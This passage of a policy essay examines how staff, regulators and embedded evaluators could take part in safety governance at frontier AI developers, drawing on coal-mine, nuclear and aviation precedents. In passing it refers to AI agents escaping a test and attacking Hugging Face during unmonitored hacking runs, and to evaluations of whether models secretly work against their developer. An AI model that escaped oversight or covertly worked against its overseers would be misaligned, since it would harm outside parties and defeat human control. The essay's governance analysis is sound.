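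Worker directors did not noticeably raise wages, so there is no clear sign that they win staff a larger share of the profits, which is what most people ask about them. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, contrary to the common fear that giving workers board seats deters investment.

Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found something similar in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (2021) compares companies the law covered with smaller ones, before and after the change. Productivity rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, and any gains in job security, health or wages were small. A later law on shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects. Interviews suggested that the representatives had mostly helped staff and management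 share information, without giving workers much more power.

In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider research on worker directors and works councils, and judged that the effects of both were zero or small and positive. One reason may be that worker directors seldom control a decision, because they are usually in a minority or face a chairman with a casting vote.

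These studies separate cause from effect better than any research on safety committees, but accidents that hurt outsiders were not among their main outcomes. A worker director who has no effect on wages might still ask a useful question about an alarm. The Finnish interviews give some reason to hope so, and better communication between teams would have helped OpenAI in July 2026 even if nobody's power had changed. Still, a developer that expects a single staff seat on its board to transform its safety record will probably be disappointed.

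### Behaviour-based safety

The main alternative to these arrangements in heavy industry is behaviour-based safety, which focuses on what individual workers do. A company uses its records of injuries and near misses to identify the actions that led to them, such as lifting a load badly or using an improvised tool, and lists the safe alternatives on a checklist. Observers, who are usually colleagues, watch people at work, mark what they see on the checklist, and tell each person the results straight away. The company posts the group's score on a chart. After a few weeks, staff review the results, fix whatever made the safe actions difficult, and update the checklist.

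At an AI developer, the checklist might cover whether an engineer confirmed that monitoring was on before starting a test, restricted the agent's internet access to what the task required, and read earlier alerts before closing a new one. Much of this would be easy to check in logs.

Behaviour-based safety isn't always management-led. Cooper's 2009 review, *Behavioral Safety Interventions*, describes three versions. Supervisors ran the first programmes in the 1970s, and workers went back to their old habits once the rewards stopped. In the 1980s, employees designed and ran many programmes themselves, with managers largely left out. The third version, from the 1990s, is a partnership in which workers observe one another and managers record their own conduct, such as whether they finished promised repairs.

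The most impressive figures come from a 1999 study by Thomas Krause and two co-authors of 73 companies with behaviour-based safety programmes. Reported injuries fell by an average of 26% in the first year and were 69% below the starting level by the fifth. The 73 companies came from a group of 229 that had introduced such programmes, and the other 156 may have had worse results. The study had no comparison group, and Krause's consultancy sold these programmes. Not every company had been running its programme for five years, so the 69% figure covers only those that had kept going that long.

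Companies also tend to start a safety programme after a bad year. If a plant usually has 20 injuries a year but had 28 last year, the number will probably fall even if management does nothing. The study counted recorded injuries, so some of the fall may also reflect less reporting. A worker whose colleagues are watching a chart climb towards 100% safe might not report a sprained wrist.

Cooper combined 17 published studies covering about 25,900 workers to find out which designs work best. He too runs a consultancy in the field. He measured each effect as the change in injuries divided by how much the injury figures normally vary. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 on this scale large, and his average was 5.2. An average that high probably reflects how the studies measured variation more than how well the checklists worked, so his comparisons between designs are more useful than his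 overall figures.

In one of Cooper's comparisons, the effect on injuries was 9.9 where workers and managers set safety targets together and 2.3 where managers or a steering committee assigned them. Cooper could not distinguish the lower figure from zero. But programmes that gave feedback without any explicit target scored 6.6, so part of the gap may be due to imposed targets doing harm. The result for jointly set targets comes from only three studies, and if those companies also had unusually good managers, that could explain the whole effect.

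The frequency of observation also seems to matter. Programmes with daily observation did well, but those with weekly observation had no statistically reliable effect on injuries. Cooper reports that nearly half of all programmes observe weekly.

DePasquale and Geller (1999), in *Critical Success Factors for Behavior-Based Safety*, complicate the case for voluntary participation. They held 31 focus groups at 20 organisations and surveyed 701 employees. Employees who had to take part reported more involvement, more trust in managers and colleagues, and greater satisfaction with their training than those whose programme was entirely voluntary. Perhaps a programme that everybody has to join feels fairer, or perhaps management had put more money into the compulsory ones. The survey measured opinions only once, so it can't establish which explanation is right, and the comparison does not show whether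 the compulsory programmes prevented more injuries.

A developer could also require people to take part without deciding everything for them. For example, it could require every engineer to join incident reviews but let engineers write the questions.

#### Hopkins's criticism

Workers have often suspected that behavioural safety programmes are a way of blaming them. *Motivating employees to accept a behavioral safety process* (2000), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, mentions that the question comes up in almost every conversation with workers and union leaders. In *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?* (2006), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, developed this suspicion into a full argument. He argues that an unsafe act is only the last link in a chain of causes, and often not the easiest one to break. If an operator has to lean over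 a hot pipe to reach a badly placed valve, moving the valve would solve the problem permanently, while an observer would have to keep reminding him to be careful.

Hopkins adds that observers miss some of the most dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to restart a process after an interruption, because it is rare and usually happens when no observation is scheduled. Checklists for front-line workers also do nothing to prevent accidents in which those workers played no part. He would rather have observers watch managers, whose conduct does most to shape an organisation's habits.

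Defenders of behaviour-based safety answer that a good programme does look for deeper causes. EHS Today's *Behavioral Safety* quotes Earl Blair, an associate of Geller's at a safety consultancy, who wrote that the approach "can and should address system causes". It surely can, since Cooper's account of the method includes removing whatever makes the safe action difficult. But observers with a checklist will mostly find what is on it, and the people who write it may not think to include a decision by their own boss.

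OpenAI, for example, decided to run its hacking tests without the usual monitoring. An observer who watched an engineer launch one of those tests correctly could still have marked every item on a checklist as satisfied.

### A workshop at an AI start-up

Very little research has examined how staff take part in writing rules inside an AI company. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop held in November 2025 at a start-up that makes AI tools for training industrial workers. The start-up has about ten people in development and related roles and does not train frontier models. Seven engineers and developers, along with a product owner, worked through 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. They noted what they already did, proposed ways to comply, and ranked the proposals by impact and effort.

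The participants found that some requirements matched work they already wanted to do. The Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, and the engineers already needed better logs to trace customers' errors, so one tool could serve both purposes. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil". Four said they would like to decide such matters with the company's governance officer, and two wanted to help carry out the decisions.

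The workshop provides almost no evidence that participation makes AI safer, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not claim that it does. They had no comparison group, did not measure accidents, and followed the results for only eight weeks. Jarvers was the company's governance officer, so the participants were judging a colleague's project, although an outside researcher helped to run it. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Even if they had been a random sample of AI engineers, which they weren't, that result would be consistent with a true share of engineers who agree anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

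The ranking suggests a risk worth testing elsewhere. Participants gave high marks to requirements that helped users or themselves. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as low impact and high effort, because these seemed to serve mainly auditors and regulators. If engineers at a frontier developer felt the same way, rules written to follow their preferences might produce excellent logs but a very weak safety case. Outsiders can't inspect the system themselves, so they need the documents that engineers find pointless.

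### What carries over to AI developers

Morantz could detect a difference of a quarter in traumatic injuries because the coal mines in her study reported about 78,000 injuries between 1993 and 2010. Suppose instead that ten AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that five of them adopt a participatory model that halves the risk. Over 20 years, the expected number of disasters would be one in the participatory group and two in the other. Chance could easily hide that difference, since there is a roughly 40% probability that the participatory group would have at least as many disasters as the other group.

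Researchers will therefore have to study smaller events and hope that whatever prevents these also prevents disasters. A similar assumption failed at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a developer could reduce the number of engineers who forget an approval form without getting better at noticing that its agents are working together.

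Near misses are closer to the disasters that matter, but reporting bias is again a severe problem because a developer that encourages staff to speak up will record more of them. Comparisons between developers should, like Morantz's, use outcomes that are hard to hide, such as intrusions that the victim discovers or the time between an automatic alert and the end of a run.

Nearly all the studies above concern workers who were protecting themselves, whereas most staff at AI developers would be protecting other people. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX and did not tell pilots about important differences from an earlier version. The crashes that followed in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, mostly from outside the company. Boeing's engineers had a union throughout. This one case shows that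 a disaster of this kind can happen even where the workforce is well organised, but not that unions are useless for protecting the public, particularly as this union had no guaranteed part in approving the design. The 24% and 65% reductions in the coal-mine studies should not be assumed to carry over to AI developers.

The third difference could count for or against participation. An experienced person can see many of the hazards in a mine. At an AI developer, a dangerous run looks like any other until somebody reads the right log, and an elected representative may be no more likely to notice it than a manager. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations split up their knowledge of a risk until nobody sees all of it. Ordinary checklists do badly against hazards like these. Meetings between people from different teams might do better, since one team may know something about the risk that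 another doesn't. The Finnish interviews support this idea a little, but nobody has tested it on hidden technical hazards.

In Cooper's review, having observers watch a whole workgroup greatly reduced injuries in stable workplaces such as factories, but had almost no effect where the people or surroundings kept changing, as on building sites. Frontier AI research is probably more like a building site, because its tools and teams change within months. A rule or checklist that works now may be out of date in six months, whoever wrote it.

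### Which functions to share

The case for sharing responsibility with staff is strongest for monitoring. The coal miners' committees inspected their own mines and accompanied government inspectors, and behaviour-based programmes depend on colleagues observing one another often. Both kinds of evidence have serious faults, but they are different faults. Morantz's estimates depend on which mines unionised, while Cooper's come from a consultant's clients. Monitoring by staff also takes little authority away from management, and if representatives find nothing, the company has lost only some working hours.

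For writing rules, the evidence favours a joint process over both alternatives. Jointly set targets did better than imposed ones in Cooper's few studies, and workers know which rules will be impossible to follow in the middle of the night. The start-up workshop is a reason not to leave the drafting entirely to engineers. However, no study reviewed here compares consultation with a real veto. Nichols and colleagues asked researchers to find out whether committees have money to spend and a right to negotiate, or whether managers merely tolerate them. Researchers can't determine this by counting committee seats.

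The effect of stop-work authority is harder to judge. The miners' committees had it, and union mines had fewer deaths, but Morantz could not separate its effect from that of everything else the union did. The argument for giving this authority to staff at AI developers still rests mainly on incentives and speed.

The studies contain almost nothing on sanctions, and none compares workplaces where colleagues help decide on punishment with workplaces where managers decide alone. Edmondson's study of nurses shows that fear of blame can keep errors out of the records, which is a reason to punish honest mistakes less, but a panel of colleagues might be just as harsh as a manager. The evidence on incident reviews is only slightly better. Hopkins's argument implies that a review should examine managers' decisions as well as the actions of the last person to touch the controls. It is reasonable to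 doubt that managers will do this thoroughly on their own, but nobody has measured how much difference it makes to include workers in the review.

A large developer could fill some of these gaps without waiting 20 years for data on disasters. A company with 40 research teams could choose 20 at random to elect safety representatives now and have the other 20 elect theirs six months later. During those six months, it could stage five harmless breaches in each team's test environment and record whether anybody stopped the run within an hour. Reporting bias could not distort the count, because the company would know how many breaches it had staged. If teams with representatives stopped the run in 70 of their 100 breaches and teams without them did so in 50, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment would cost far less than halting a large training run for two days,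 and its results would be more relevant to AI developers than another study of factories.

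## How regulators, auditors and other outsiders limit these roles

A developer that ran such an experiment could still suppress the result or abolish the representatives' positions afterwards. Outsiders can take away some of those choices by setting minimum rights for staff, forbidding anyone in the company to waive a rule, inspecting the company, settling deadlocks between management and staff, and punishing violations. The main AI laws mostly require companies to document how they manage risk and report on it, and they give elected staff representatives no role. US aviation and nuclear power regulators have gone much further.

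### Minimum duties under AI laws and codes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in another way.

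The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility for risk into four parts. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors them. A head of audit or someone similar tells the board whether the whole system works, and a board committee or comparable body oversees the system. A company that does all this can presume it has met the measure, though it may choose another arrangement. In 2024, Anthropic's chief science officer became its Responsible Scaling Officer. That arrangement would fit this template only if an executive with no role in research did the monitoring.

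Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns. These all concern employees as individuals, so a developer could satisfy every one without holding an election, forming a committee or consulting anybody before a decision.

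The reporting duties have the same gap. By the time a model goes on the EU market, the developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk and describes how the company decided to go ahead. The developer must state whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced the decision, but not whether staff objected. Requiring this would add very little work, since Anthropic already passes its employees' comments on a draft Risk Report to the board.

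California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance practices. Each developer chooses those practices. It could comply by letting the chief executive decide everything, or by requiring elected staff to agree before any rule takes effect. The state can then fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

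If staff persuaded a developer to write an elected safety committee into its framework, ignoring the committee would breach state law. The company could still remove the committee without anyone's consent by publishing a revised framework with a justification.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

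The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

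Apart from whistleblower protection, staff get very little from any of these.

| Instrument | Main governance duty | Part for staff or their representatives | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Divide responsibility for risk and promote a healthy risk culture | Surveys and room to challenge decisions, but no seat for representatives | The Act binds; signing the code is optional |
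| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | None, unless the developer writes it in | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | None, unless the developer writes it in | Yes, from January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, outside assessment and a board committee | A place on the internal team, if management gives them one | No |

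### Rules that nobody in the company can waive

A minimum standard offers little protection if a manager can grant an exception whenever a deadline is close. Staff may want exceptions too. For example, the hypothetical London committee could vote five to four to allow hacking tests without monitoring, even though the people at risk had no vote.

An American nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out, for example, how many backup pumps must be in working order. If a pump breaks and the plant can't repair it within the permitted time, the operators must shut the reactor down or take another action the specification allows. Neither the plant manager nor the union can grant more time. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can relax the requirement.

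The rules allow plant staff to depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would protect people equally well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator, who understands the reactor, must approve the departure.

AI developers face hardly any rules of this kind. Signatories of the EU code may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they define what is acceptable and judge whether the model qualifies. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, so an employee can't waive that right by contract. Neither the code nor SB 53 contains a rule as concrete as "no hacking test runs without monitoring".

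AI changes faster than reactors do, so a detailed rule about AI tests might be obsolete within a year, and a regulator would need months to amend it. A short list of general prohibitions would last longer. Managers and staff could then write the detailed rules together, as long as these were at least as strict as the list.

### Audits and official inspection

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories to the Code must also give the AI Office their model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The AI Office therefore sees more than most of a developer's employees do, but management writes the reports.

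The code also provides for independent evaluators to test models already on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against them for their findings and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are good for studying a model, but they don't entitle an evaluator to read the alert log or question the engineer who was on call.

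American states have also turned to outside audits, as in Illinois's SB 315. How much an audit helps staff depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, and the framework gives staff no role, a company whose engineers are afraid to speak up can still get a clean report.

Two California bills of 2025 dealt with auditors and certifiers rather than elected staff. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct, and would have bound auditors but not developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Certifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and a developer who chose the most lenient one would still have gained the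 defence.

Federal inspection is optional too. The White House's June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

Any of these inspectors could learn a lot from talking to staff, but how much they learn depends on who picks the interviewees. If 20 of a developer's 400 engineers have seen a manager dismiss a serious alert, an inspector who interviews 15 engineers at random has about a 54% chance of meeting at least one of them. With 30 interviews, the chance is about 80%. If management picks the interviewees or sits in on the interviews, the chance of hearing about the alert may be close to zero.

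### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models.

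Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, which was an awkward choice because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

The arrangement with METR, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without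 revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it does | Publication |
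|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and practices with employee-like access | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against the company | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
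| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. The fourth assessor is Transluce, another AI research organisation.

It is less clear whether evaluators may speak to staff in private. METR proposed on 14 October that developers should allow it. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But an engineer with a complaint about her manager also needs to know that nobody will tell him what she said, and press accounts of the arrangement do not mention such a guarantee.

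Apollo has agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Technical failures will therefore become public more easily than management failures. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish what it finds. If she adds that her manager told her to ignore the gap, there may be no log to check, and OpenAI would have to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

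Redaction has already limited what METR could publish about Anthropic. In a separate project that began before the embedded programme, METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, held about 15 interviews with staff, and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

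Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but not for keeping them from a regulator or an elected representative under a duty of secrecy.

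METR can also disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may still keep its own view. An evaluator under these arrangements can embarrass a company but can't stop a run or require a second vote.

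Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they will have to read an enormous volume of documents while designing their own tests. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station at large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of experience.

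### How the nuclear regulator protects dissent

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They too have employee-like access, but federal rules require it, not an agreement with the company. A plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and it may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. The industry covers most of the NRC's budget through fees but doesn't choose its inspectors, and an inspector normally has to move to another site after seven years.

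The NRC also cares whether staff feel able to speak. In a policy statement of 1996, it set out its expectation of a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation, both with their managers and with the regulator. Its later guidance describes what this involves:

- Managers learn how to respond to a concern and how to recognise retaliation.
- Staff who don't trust their manager can go to an employee concerns programme outside the usual chain of command.
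- The company tells employees what it did about their concern.
- Senior managers review serious disciplinary action in advance, to make sure that it isn't retaliation and to consider how colleagues will see it.
- Contractors have the same freedom to speak, and the plant operator checks that they do.

The policy statement and guidance aren't binding, but a separate NRC regulation forbids retaliation, and the NRC can fine a company that breaks it. Inspectors also ask workers whether they would report a problem. In 2016 the NRC concluded that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, so it sent a public letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the plant. Regulators can thus intervene before an accident and without proving that the company punished a particular person.

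The NRC went further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had complained for years about retaliation. In October 1996 it ordered the owner to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent, NRC-approved organisation to oversee the plan. That organisation talked to staff, watched how managers treated complaints and reported to both the regulator and the company. The NRC lifted the order in March 1999, by which time it had allowed only one of the plant's three reactors to restart.

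An AI developer could adopt most of this voluntarily. If OpenAI had held such a review before it dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, an executive from outside their chain of command would have considered whether the dismissals looked like punishment for speaking up. The review might not have changed the decision, but it would have left a record for a regulator to examine.

The nuclear model protects each worker who speaks up, but it does not give workers an elected representative or a vote on the rules. Union representatives can use its channels as employees, not as the workers' side of a committee.

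### Settling a deadlock

American aviation gives unions a vote through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The program encourages pilots to report mistakes, such as descending below an assigned altitude, that they might otherwise hide because they could lose their licence or job. An airline joins by signing an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and, where the employees have one, their union. Joining is voluntary, and any party can withdraw.

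Each programme has an event review committee of three, with one member each from the airline's management, the union and the FAA.

1. The pilot files a report, normally within 24 hours of the end of her working day.
2. The committee decides whether to accept it. It excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or an intentional disregard for safety.
3. The committee investigates and agrees on a remedy, such as extra training for the pilot or a clearer procedure for everyone.
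4. If the pilot completes the training, the FAA closes the case without penalising her. If she refuses, she can lose the programme's protection.

The three members decide by consensus. Under FAA guidance, each must find the decision acceptable but doesn't have to think it is the best one. If they can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA member decides. The airline and the union therefore can't get their way by refusing to agree, and both have a reason to compromise. The Swedish inspector who rules on a stoppage and the chair of a German conciliation committee give the two sides a similar reason to compromise.

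ASAP depends on trust between employer and union. At American Airlines, the pilots' programme lapsed in 2008 because the two sides could not agree how far it should protect pilots from company discipline. In 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general said that the FAA's unclear guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse of ASAP, and that some people treated it as an amnesty.

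The OpenAI responders who dealt with the alert of 27 June 2026 advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under an ASAP-style agreement, a responder who had doubts the next morning could have reported her own decision to a committee made up of an infrastructure manager, an elected engineer and an official. If the team that saw the message board in May had reported too, the same committee would have had both reports.

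Encouraging reports and finding a third committee member with authority would both be harder than in aviation. Pilots hold federal licences, so the FAA can offer to waive a serious penalty in return for a report. Engineers at AI developers have no such licence and mostly fear their employer, so the employer would have to promise not to discipline them. An embedded evaluator could take the third seat by contract and break ties about internal discipline, but couldn't promise that the state attorney general won't sue.

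None of the main AI laws provides a tiebreaker of this kind, so management decides when staff and managers at a developer disagree about a rule.

### Punishment

A penalty affects decisions inside a company only if it is large compared with the cost of complying. In the illustrative example, halting a training run for two days cost $4 million. A developer certain to pay SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would still save $3 million by letting the run continue. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is also less than the cost of the halt.

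The EU can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, well above the cost of the halt. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a representative has a much better case for a halt if she can cite a penalty this large.

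Reporting deadlines put some pressure on developers. Signatories of the EU code must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so under this rule its report would have been due by 25 July. The report must describe the chain of events that led to the breach. A final report must add the root causes, which the code defines mostly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and safeguard failures. The code doesn't expressly require companies to name the manager or engineer who let the test continue, so a company could leave that out.

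### Who speaks for people outside the company

The public has no seat in any of these arrangements. The EU code mentions community consultations and frequent dialogue with affected people, but only as examples of how to gather information, and the developer decides whom to invite. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the developer or the authorities. Elected officials probably represent them best. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, answers to voters, though he usually acts after harm has occurred.

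A large customer, such as a hospital group, could refuse to buy a model unless the developer reports near misses to it and lets an auditor interview staff. But customers also want cheap and capable models, and an escaped agent may attack people who are not customers. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, but it is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

Insurers have long helped improve safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with regular boiler inspections. An insurer of AI developers could offer a lower premium to a company whose engineers may halt a training run. If that authority cut the yearly chance of a $200 million breach from 3% to 2%, the insurer would save an average of $2 million a year and could pass some of this on. If the policy paid out no more than $50 million, the saving would be only $500,000. With that cap, the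 insurer would lose no more from a $20 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so insurers have little reason to worry about the worst cases.

Investors can vote and can sue over false statements, which gives a listed company a reason to describe its safety practices accurately. At Anthropic, however, the co-founders can outvote all ordinary shareholders. Shareholders also profit from an early release, so they aren't natural representatives of the public.

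A company could set up a standing board of outsiders, like the independent ethics body that the DeepMind campaigners want. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that such a board could oversee releases, review the company's risk management and receive whistleblowers' reports. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but other boards have failed. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

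The Axon board could not delay the announcement. Even the modest British right to consultation "in good time" would have given its members grounds to complain beforehand. On the hypothetical London committee, two members nominated by outside groups could vote on any rule that affects people outside the company. They would need training and a duty of secrecy, and management shouldn't choose them. Making them legitimate representatives would be harder, because there is no way to hold an election among everyone an AI agent might harm.

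### Capture, box-ticking and lost candour

Inspectors can become too close to the companies they inspect. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators published after the 737 MAX crashes, 39% of the responding employees in this role said they perceived undue pressure. Embedded evaluators are in a better position because the developer doesn't employ them. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, set the terms of access and can decline to renew an agreement, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

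The NRC responds by choosing the inspectors itself, funding them through fees and rotating them. Another option is to let a third party watch the inspector. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the company and the right to sue when the regulator won't act. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. A union can sometimes fill this role, but it protects the public less when it and the company both want to keep a plant open or a share price high.

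Outside rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety. A developer could appoint the right executives, send out the recommended survey, file every report on time and still run hacking tests without monitoring. Inspectors can partly address this by checking things that are hard to stage. They can pick alerts at random and ask who dealt with them, interview engineers without their managers, or set off a harmless breach without warning and time the response. Even a duty met only on paper can help staff, because an engineer who wants monitoring can point to the company's written promise to provide it.

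Schuett and colleagues warn that a developer's teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an outside board's review. The same could happen with six METR employees working in the developer's offices. An agreement can reduce this risk by stating exactly which systems and decisions the evaluator will not check.

For a company that depends on staff to report their own mistakes, the most serious of these objections is the loss of candour. An engineer may write less if everything she writes can reach a regulator, a court or a newspaper. ASAP addresses this by having the FAA give up the penalty when a pilot reports her mistake, and federal rules restrict public release of the report. The public therefore sees less, and has to trust that the union and the regulator read the reports properly.

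An AI developer could likewise protect staff who report honest mistakes but not deliberate breaches, as ASAP does. The protection should also exclude decisions by senior managers. An engineer who misreads an alert needs protection before she will admit it, but an executive who decides to run a test without monitoring has had time to think. Outsiders can require him to put his reasons in writing without losing much candour.
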